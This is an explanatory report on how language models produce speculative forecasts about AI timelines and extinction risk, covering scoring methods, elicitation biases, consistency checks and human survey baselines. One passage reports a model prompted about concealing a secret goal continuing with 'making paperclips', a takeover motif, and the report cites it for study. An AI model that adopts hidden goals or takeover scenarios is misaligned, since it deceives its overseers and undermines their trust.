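# Whose future a language model describes when asked to speculate

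## Questions about the future that cannot be checked, and where a model's answer could come from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them when machines will surpass human abilities, whether humanity will survive that, and what daily life will be like in 2050. The models usually answer, often with a number. Nobody can yet tell whether these answers are right, but researchers can study where they come from, because the models learned from text written by people with very different views of the future.

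The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for example, asked AI researchers how likely they think it is that progress in AI will one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. It is hard to say whether that is a good answer, because the usual way of grading a forecast does not work here.

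### Why accuracy scores fail

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance in next month's election scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. The score rewards honesty because, if the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

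A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a careless guess often beats a careful estimate on one question. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project (a large forecasting tournament), estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. Rare events can require more. Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster always answers 10% while another always answers 1%. The first forecaster's expected lead is 0.0081 per question, and that lead reaches two standard errors after roughly 180 independent questions.

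Researchers can collect many forecasts with known outcomes about elections, prices and wars. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares AI systems with human forecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and public data series. Its questions have horizons from seven days to ten years, and it scores each forecast when the outcome is known. The extinction question cannot be scored this way because the survey gave it no end date, so humanity's continued survival never settles it.

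Adding a date to a question does not always make it possible to check the answers fairly. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which the user jzima posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers extinction from any cause and closes in January 2100. About 1,800 forecasters have put the chance at 1%. If people are still here in 2100, an answer of 1% will have a squared error of 0.0001 and an answer of 10% will have one of 0.01, where lower is better. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to score the answers. Every score that anyone could collect therefore favours the lower forecast, whatever the real risk was.

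An unresolvable question is one whose answer nobody can check within any useful time. Forecasting researchers have looked for other ways to score answers to such questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. On questions that did resolve, these forecasters were as accurate as those rewarded under an ordinary accuracy score. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar method in a tournament on existential risk, which asked participants to predict one another's forecasts because the long-run forecasts would go unscored for so long.

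Reciprocal scoring has a known weakness that is serious for language models. Karger and colleagues imagine forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If they all submit the figure from a quick web search, they all predict one another correctly and collect the prize. The remedy is to recruit at least one person who the others know will work hard to find the true answer. The quick-search figure was very likely in a language model's training data. A high reciprocal score would therefore mean that the model can reproduce what people think, which is what needs to be explained.

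### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers begin with a corpus, a body of text that now runs to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and comes overwhelmingly from the web. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This stage produces a base model, which might continue the opening "By 2100, artificial intelligence will have" as a consultancy report, a novel or an angry forum post. The probability of each depends on what the corpus contains.

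The later stages of training, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, collect judgments about which of two replies is better, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model has learned to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

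What the user reads at the end is a sample. The model defines a probability for every possible reply, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(reply | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Software draws one token, appends it to the text, and draws the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as following a single path through a branching tree. Suppose that, when asked how likely an event is, a model gives the answer "10%" a probability of 0.5, "5%" a probability of 0.3 and "20%" a probability of 0.2. One query returns only one of these figures. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of a final figure is its average probability across all possible lines of reasoning, weighted by how likely each line is. A model's answer to a speculative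 question is therefore best thought of as a distribution, with a centre and a spread.

A model's answer about the future need not be a belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted claims that science has since rejected. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. When prompted, the model identified itself as the character every time, but the probes' scores for the character's false beliefs barely changed. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on in-character answers shifted those scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. A deeper form of character training shifted them by 0.12, and the model then maintained the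 character's false claims in 62% of challenges, compared with 14% after the lighter fine-tuning.

So the link between output and internal state depends on how the model came to speak as it does. It is unclear how far this applies to forecasts. The probes learned from statements with known truth values, which a claim about 2100 lacks. Sturgeon and colleagues also concede that the probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text. This would be a serious problem for a much-repeated prediction, which a probe could classify as true just because it is common.

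### Five candidate sources

Published expert surveys and forecasts are the most obvious source for a number in a model's answer. They mostly reach the web as headlines that give one median or mean instead of a thousand individual answers. A model that had learned from those headlines would give figures close to the experts' median or mean but leave out most of their disagreement.

Popular opinion enters a corpus through comment sections, forums and personal blogs. A model drawing on these should give scattered answers, with reasons common in public debate, such as jobs or distrust of technology companies.

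Fiction and futurist writing rarely give percentages, so their influence should be easier to see in a model's scenarios and recurring motifs, such as the machine that turns on its makers, than in its probabilities. There is some direct evidence that models draw on such writing. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of the runaway machine in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), an assistant fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters took on some of the characters' traits. That experiment concerns behaviour after deliberate training on stories, though, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

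Post-training could supply caution, a preferred style, a few recurring motifs, or a position. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with US opinion polls and found that models tuned on human feedback leaned more towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models did. One tuned model put more than 99% of its probability on approval of President Biden, though no large group of Americans is that close to unanimous about him. They also mention early Anthropic models whose output denied that AI is an existential threat to humanity. These models are old, and the polls covered only the United States, on topics from health and privacy to politics, but the results show that post-training can shift the typical answer and sharply reduce the variety of answers. If it does the same to answers about the future,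 a base model and the assistant made from it should disagree.

The last possible source is the model's own reasoning from facts, which is more plausible than it was a few years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation, and the leading system searches for current information and combines several models. Still, models can plainly get from evidence to a sensible probability on questions whose answers later become known. They may not do this when asked about extinction. If they do, changing the relevant facts in the prompt should change the probability they give.

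If one source dominated, the answers should look roughly like this:

| Source | Centre | Spread | Reasons given | Tropes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys and forecasts | Close to published medians or means; varies with question wording as the surveys do | Narrow if the model repeats headline figures; as wide as the experts' if it learned their individual views | Surveys, researchers, technical arguments about control | Few |
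| Popular opinion | Close to polls of the public | Wide, with differences by country and politics | Jobs, news events, trust in companies and governments | Those current in news and social media |
| Fiction and futurist writing | Pulled towards catastrophe or utopia | Two clusters, with little between them | A plot: who builds the machine, what it wants, how it escapes | Many, and recognisable from known works |
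| Post-training | Differs between a base model and its assistant, and between developers | Narrow across repeated samples | Caveats, balanced lists, stock phrases | A few favourites that recur across unrelated prompts |
| Reasoning from facts | Moves when the facts in the prompt change; need not match any human group | Narrows as the prompt supplies better evidence | Steps that alter the number if one removes them | Only those that the argument needs |

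Some cells overlap. Answers clustered narrowly around a published figure could come from survey headlines or post-training, and we could distinguish the two only by looking at the base model's answers. Citing a survey is also ambiguous, because a model that looks up what experts think before answering, as a careful human forecaster would, is both echoing and reasoning.

### Why the sources are hard to separate

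People mixed these sources long before any model was trained on them. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, reports interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK. One named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key influence on their choice of career. Science fiction, including Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, dominated discussion of the societies their research might lead to. In those novels, humans live in abundance alongside far more capable machines. An expert's survey answer may therefore have fiction in it. Nobody knows how much, since *What AI researchers read*, the journal article on these interviews, presents them as a pilot study.

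Survey figures also circulate in secondary sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, gives researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk as 14.4% and cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI for it. A model could learn such a number from an encyclopedia, a campaign page or a review without having been trained on the original paper. Whether to call the number expert opinion or popular writing is then largely a matter of convention.

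Two studies measure what kinds of text web corpora contain, but neither counts predictions about the future. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, including academic writing and a merged class of comment sections and forums, and finds that their shares are very unequal. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, for features of storytelling. It finds that narrative is spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats, and that passages from a single source vary so much that the source's label is a poor guide to how much narrative it contains. Its definition of an event excludes future and hypothetical events, so a passage that only imagines the year 2100 would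 score low on that part of the scale.

Each source's share of the training data also depends on the developer's filters. Wettig and colleagues found that a popular filter for educational value favours much the same material as a data mixture tuned for an exam-style knowledge test. That mixture was heavy on science and academic writing, so the filter probably gives expert sources more weight relative to forum posts. Another filter keeps web pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4, an earlier assistant. A base model trained on those pages already writes somewhat like an assistant before its own post-training begins, so comparing it with the finished assistant does not fully isolate the effect of post-training.

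## How a speculative answer is drawn from a model

The same model can answer a question about superhuman machines with a year, a probability, a refusal or a short story, depending on how someone asks. Elicitation, the procedure that produces the answer, covers the wording, the format, the number of samples and the software settings. Some of these choices change survey-style answers more than human populations differ from each other, so they matter a good deal for any claim about whose views a model reproduces.

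### The main procedures

The simplest procedure is to ask the model one direct question, but in 2024 this often failed. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 when superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony would arrive. Most replies opened with an apology for being unable to predict such things, and those with dates gave ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100. Refusal seems to be less of an obstacle now, since Kauk could report a median across 241 models.

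A single reply is one draw from a distribution, so researchers often ask the same question many times. How much the replies vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. If an answer is a single token with probability p, sampling at temperature T gives it a probability proportional to p^(1/T). In the earlier example, "10%" had a probability of 0.5, so it will make up about half of a large sample at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 its probability rises to 0.66, and at temperature 0 every reply is "10%", so a study run at that setting cannot measure spread. Kauk's study also examined run-to-run reliability and reasoning effort.

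Researchers can also request a probability or a year together with an interval, such as a range that should contain the true date with 80% probability. This gives a second kind of spread, which need not match the spread between samples. A model that replies "2045, with a range of 2032 to 2080" every time gives a range 48 years wide but shows no variation between runs. It is not obvious which spread to compare with the disagreement among human experts. The stated range is the natural counterpart of a single expert's interval, and the variation between samples is closer to the variation between experts, though samples from one model are much less independent than different people.

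A persona prompt asks the model to answer as somebody, such as an AI researcher or a retired teacher in Brazil. Using such prompts to reconstruct a whole population can give inaccurate results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Prompts optimised on real human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94, so another country's average answers were still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing its citizens. The study used opinion questions, and a persona may work better for AI researchers, whose forecasts are published, than for a national public.

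Another approach is to ask for a story set in the future and examine its assumptions. This avoids refusals and reveals motifs that a percentage would hide. However, a story is poor evidence about probability because stories need conflict. A novelist who thinks AI will almost certainly go well may still write about it going badly.

Professional futurists often distinguish between possible futures (what could happen), probable futures (what is likely to happen) and preferable futures (what someone would like to happen). Asking a model for each separately shows whether its output distinguishes them. If its probable and preferable futures are nearly identical, its forecasts may partly reflect post-training that rewards encouraging replies. Open requests, such as one to describe life in 2050, are the most ambiguous because they don't specify which kind of future to describe.

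### The prompt as the beginning of a document

All of these procedures affect what kind of document the model continues. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a prompt as a condition: the model predicts what text would most probably follow, given that the prompt exists. They gave an OpenAI model from 2022 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the task of making AI systems do what people intend. The model continued that there is no single solution, which is roughly what a real article with that title would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is an AI safety research group), the same model, with the same knowledge of the subject, wrote an introduction that announced a full solution.

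On this account, a question formatted like a questionnaire should produce survey-like answers, and an opening such as "It was the spring of 2061" should produce text that reads like a novel. The effect should be strongest in base models. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible in many post-trained models too, but they are unsure.

Every document in a training corpus was written before the corpus was collected, so any text in it dated 2050 was written by someone imagining that year. A model that has learned this should continue a newspaper article dated 2050 as fiction or as a present-day exercise in futurism, and might draw very little on its own expectations about 2050. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time behaved this way. When they asked one of these models whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it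 had accepted with an earlier date, even when the text contained no other clue to the year.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The same article could fail when dated 2050 and pass when dated 2100. The model also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, so it was not very sensitive to dates in general. They had originally included an example in which adding a future date improved an answer, but removed it after further tests made them doubt that the effect was real.

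Newer assistants don't treat every mention of the future as a cue for fiction. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about events due by dates up to 2028 and received ordinary probabilities. But a question about the future differs from an article that claims to come from it, because real forecasts of 2050 are common, while any newspaper from 2050 has to be invented. This is a reason to prefer prompts that ask for a present-day forecast when one wants a forecast. It would also be easy to repeat the newspaper test on a current model, with the same article under a range of dates.

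Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies, both of which only a developer could apply. One is to label training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that a user could request a document from a reliable source in a given future year. The other is to train on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has already trained on.

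### Iterated in-context learning

Because GPT-4 wouldn't answer directly, Zhu and Griffiths borrowed an indirect method from psychology. It is meant to recover a prior, the probability distribution that someone holds over the possible answers before seeing any evidence. For superhuman AI it worked as follows:

1. Tell GPT-4 to suppose that AI reaches human-level intelligence by some year T, and ask "when might it surpass human capabilities in all areas?" GPT-4 must reply with a single year, h.
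2. Draw a new T at random, with every year from 2024 to h equally likely.
3. Ask the same question with the new T, and continue.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 iterations each at temperature 1, with 2200 as the latest starting year. They took the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior. The other two events were zero carbon emissions, for which they supposed that the world reaches 100% renewable energy by T, and a Mars colony, for which they supposed that people colonise the Moon by T. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

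The method depends on an assumption about how GPT-4 chooses h. By Bayes' rule, someone with a prior p(h) who learns T should end up with the posterior distribution

p(h | T) ∝ p(T | h) × p(h)

where p(T | h), the likelihood, is the probability of encountering T if h is the true answer. Here it is uniform: 1/(h − 2024) for any T between 2024 and h. If the model samples its answer from this posterior, the chain alternates between drawing T given h and drawing h given T. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and in the long run the values of h follow the prior p(h), wherever the chain began.

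Zhu and Griffiths first tried the method on quantities for which psychologists had already estimated human priors, including men's lifespans, film takings and baking times. The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched the human ones, though they had to compare the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as plots. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate them.

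A uniform likelihood is harder to defend for the speculative questions. It makes sense for lifespans, because we might meet a stranger at any point in his life. There is no similar reason to think that human-level AI arrives at a random point between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI, and the prompt does not suggest it. Zhu and Griffiths chose the uniform distribution to minimize their assumptions.

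The following illustration shows what can go wrong. Imagine a model that always answers "ten years after the first stage". It has no opinion about when anything will happen. If its answers average m, the next first-stage year averages (2024 + m)/2, and the next answer comes ten years later. The chain settles where

m = (2024 + m)/2 + 10

which gives m = 2044. The distance from 2044 halves on average with each round, so even a chain that starts with an answer of 2200 is within five years of it after five more rounds. The random draws of T also produce a plausible-looking spread, with a standard deviation of about seven years and a median of about 2043. That is a year away from GPT-4's median for superhuman AI. Fixed delays of about 11 and 14 years would reproduce the medians for zero carbon emissions and Mars.

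GPT-4 may not have followed such a rule, but the example shows that a chain can settle on a stable, sensible-looking distribution of dates without any prior over dates, if the model isn't sampling from a Bayesian posterior. The date would then depend on the experimenters' choices as well as on the model. If they had drawn T only from the later half of the interval, the ten-year rule would have settled at 2064. Zhu and Griffiths mention that experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2047. The closeness of 2042 to that date is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from experts, because an arbitrary rule comes just as close.

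The answers within the chains could help show whether a model is drawing on a prior over dates or applying the ten-year rule. A model with a prior concentrated in the 2040s should leave a long gap after a first stage in 2028 and usually a much shorter one after a first stage in 2060. If the model is applying the ten-year rule, the gap will be the same every time.

In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) found a related problem in one of the validation tasks. GPT-4 saw how many of 10 coin tosses had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and this prediction set the coin's bias for the next round. The chains ended near all heads or all tails, which Zhu and Griffiths took to be a prior like people's. Cui and Yu point out that a model that only scales up what it sees, from 7 in 10 to 70 in 100, would also produce this pattern. With such a model,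 all ten tosses eventually agree, and the estimate then stays fixed. A chain that begins with 7 heads will end at all heads with probability 0.7, so the result reflects the starting point.

They therefore propose starting the chains from different values, since the output of a real Gibbs sampler eventually stops depending on its starting value. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on the coin task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it, with a distribution centred on a fair coin instead of the two extremes. All the models they tested passed on lifespans. However, the test would not detect the ten-year rule, because its output also stops depending on the starting value. Cui and Yu allow that a deterministic process might behave this way, although they think such behaviour typically indicates a specific prior. The ten-year rule does contain a fixed assumption, but it concerns the delay between two events and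 not the date of either.

Researchers disagree about whether models approximate Bayesian inference at all. The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who trained small models on synthetic text and explained their learning from examples in a prompt as inference about a hidden concept that the examples share. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy. It requires that, on average, a prediction does not drift as the model conditions on further data that it has generated itself. They found violations and concluded that the Bayesian account is false. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found more support for the account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. In their coin-flip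 experiments, models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the error came from poor priors.

Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that models update probabilities much more accurately when they can reason before answering. Models that had to state probabilities immediately strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence, even in a simple problem with an exact solution. When the newer models could reason first, their answers to that problem were almost exact. GPT-4 had no chance to do this because it had to reply with only a year. Reasoning alone would not fix the method, though, because a model that can apply Bayes' rule to a prior stated in the prompt may still have no settled prior about superhuman AI.

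### Wording, order, forced choice and language

Direct questions avoid these assumptions, but the answers change with details that should not matter. Most of the evidence is about opinions and values, so it applies only partly to forecasts.

The order of the answer options strongly affects which one a model chooses. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) altered survey questions in ways known to affect people's answers. *QSTN* (2025), a later paper that draws on this work, reports that all nine models favoured an option more when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Larger models' answers changed less. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20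 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving the model a persona did not remove the effect.

Khan and colleagues judged the size of such shifts by comparing them with differences between countries. They reversed the scales in an international opinion survey, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. The resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a resemblance to a particular country. This problem affects questions that list options, such as "extremely good", "neutral" and "extremely bad" outcomes of AI, but not requests for a free-form percentage.

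Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to hold an opinion. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others when it must choose between them. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries using a scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons and the ranking disappeared. The neutral answer may itself come from post-training, so this does not prove that the model has no such tendency. But a question that allows only "AI will save us" or "AI will destroy us" will make a model appear to believe one or the other. Studies differ on the general direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which choices move closer to random after correcting for option order and labels, another in which cultural effects grow when models answer freely, and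 a third that finds the formats fairly consistent.

The language a model writes in also affects its answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares passages that 11 models wrote in 16 languages on 14 political topics, using prompts that asked for a case in favour, a case against or a neutral account. On AI regulation, a topic close to the subject of this report, the models' neutral position varied about three times as much between languages as between models. The differences between languages also changed from topic to topic, so no fixed correction for each language would remove them. However, 88% of the total variance lay between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and it came mostly from how the prompt was formulated rather than from random sampling. Asking one question a hundred times would miss most of this variation, so it is better to ask many versions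 of the question a few times each.

Some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to models in the country's four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused so many of the Romansh questions that the Romansh figure is based on about 28 answers.

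The shifts between languages do not always follow real differences between their speakers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey on whether a model's medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to them. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans preferred adaptation, compared with 35% of Germans. The models' answers showed the opposite pattern, favouring consistency when the prompts were in English and adaptation when they were in German.

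Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it answered 3%. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", and it answered 10%.

### Consistency checks

Those two answers cannot both be right, and we can know this without waiting for 2027, which makes consistency checks attractive for unresolvable questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten rules that probabilities must obey and questions to test them, including a set about events up to 2028. For five of the rules, the table gives an illustrative example about AI and the share of the 2028 tests that GPT-4o failed.

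| Rule | Condition | Illustration | GPT-4o failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Superhuman AI arrives by 2050; it does not | 49% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | Humanity is extinct by 2100; no human is alive in 2100 | 37% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Superhuman AI arrives by 2040; it arrives by 2050 | 7% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Superhuman AI arrives by 2050; humanity is extinct by 2100 | 66% |
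| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | Extinction, with and without a treaty on AI | 35% |

A failure here means more than a rounding error. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a clever trader could guarantee. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities a and b, this profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

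The measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which is the threshold for a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so 1% and 89% give about 0.06, even though they also miss the correct total by ten points. This is useful for questions about extinction, where many answers are close to zero.

The consistency of a model's forecasts depends heavily on whether the questions share a conversation. Filbry and colleagues tested negation, ordering and paraphrase on 30 sets of questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the tests failed for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of Donbas (80%) than at least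 70% (60%). When all the related questions appeared in one chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and the open model Gemma 4 failed once in 30. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, since its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes of a single event.

So the models can apply the rules, but their separate answers don't appear to come from one stored set of probabilities. A researcher who asks for the chance of superhuman AI by 2030, 2040 and 2050 in a single prompt will probably get a neat rising curve, with the later numbers fitted to the earlier ones. Asking about each date in a separate chat better tests whether the model has a stable distribution over dates. Filbry and colleagues applied this test strictly, counting any deviation, however small, even though some deviation is just sampling noise.

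In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and ran each question ten times. Averaging the runs reduced violations of the adding-up rules by about 42% and violations of the ordering rule by about 53%. A good part of the inconsistency was therefore noise, though much of it remained after averaging.

Consistency is only a modest guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing and answers 50% to everything still passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence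 checks. When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest fully consistent set, the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. When they asked another language model to make the forecasts consistent, without training it for the task, the score became 4% worse. Training a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one improved the score by 9.3%, but that training relied on questions with known outcomes, which are not available for human extinction.

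## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Anyone who claims that a model's forecasts match those of experts or the public has to know what those people expect. Researchers have asked several groups about superhuman AI and its dangers. The answers vary widely within each group and with the wording of the question. Human groups also break some of the consistency rules that GPT-4o broke.

### Who answered

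Kauk took the extinction question from what is apparently the largest survey of AI researchers ever conducted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part, only 15% of those contacted. A rate this low would distort the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance and found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

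In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They argued in teams for several months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Forty-two percent had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

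The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered new questions every month since mid-2025. It has more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Many of the public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so they may know more about AI than most Americans, even though the institute weights their answers to match the national population.

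For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed a group closer to the general public. In 2024 they invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, first online and then by post, and 1,026 answered.

### When machines will surpass people

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's estimates, and the average of these curves reached 50% in 2047. They also asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that average reached 50% in 2116.

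An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the gaps were 75 and 104 years.

In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) consider several explanations for the 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and occupations, without settling on one. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a hard case, people may have chosen a later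 date. They may also have been thinking about physical work, or about how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

The researchers' answers also depended on the format of the question. Half of them received three fixed probabilities and supplied a year for each, and the others received three fixed years and supplied a probability for each. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% date in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. A study that asks a model for a year should therefore compare the answer with 2040, because the researchers who gave that date also supplied years.

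Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for the question about tasks, so the estimate moved by 13 years in little more than a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that all five kinds of forecaster it reviews have shortened their estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. If a model answers 2060, the date may come from an old survey rather than from any disagreement with current experts.

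The LEAP panel answered a similar question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, though the institute's heading for this result omits the condition. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

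The panel may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Changing the definition of AGI can change the forecast, even when the forecasters are largely the same. In a summary of the 2022 tournament, Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts 2046, for a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a classic Atari game. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely it was that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour, or transform the economy just as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 13%, and the experts' was 25%. More people answered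 the later question, and they had no incentive to be accurate, but the difference in definition probably explains most of the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

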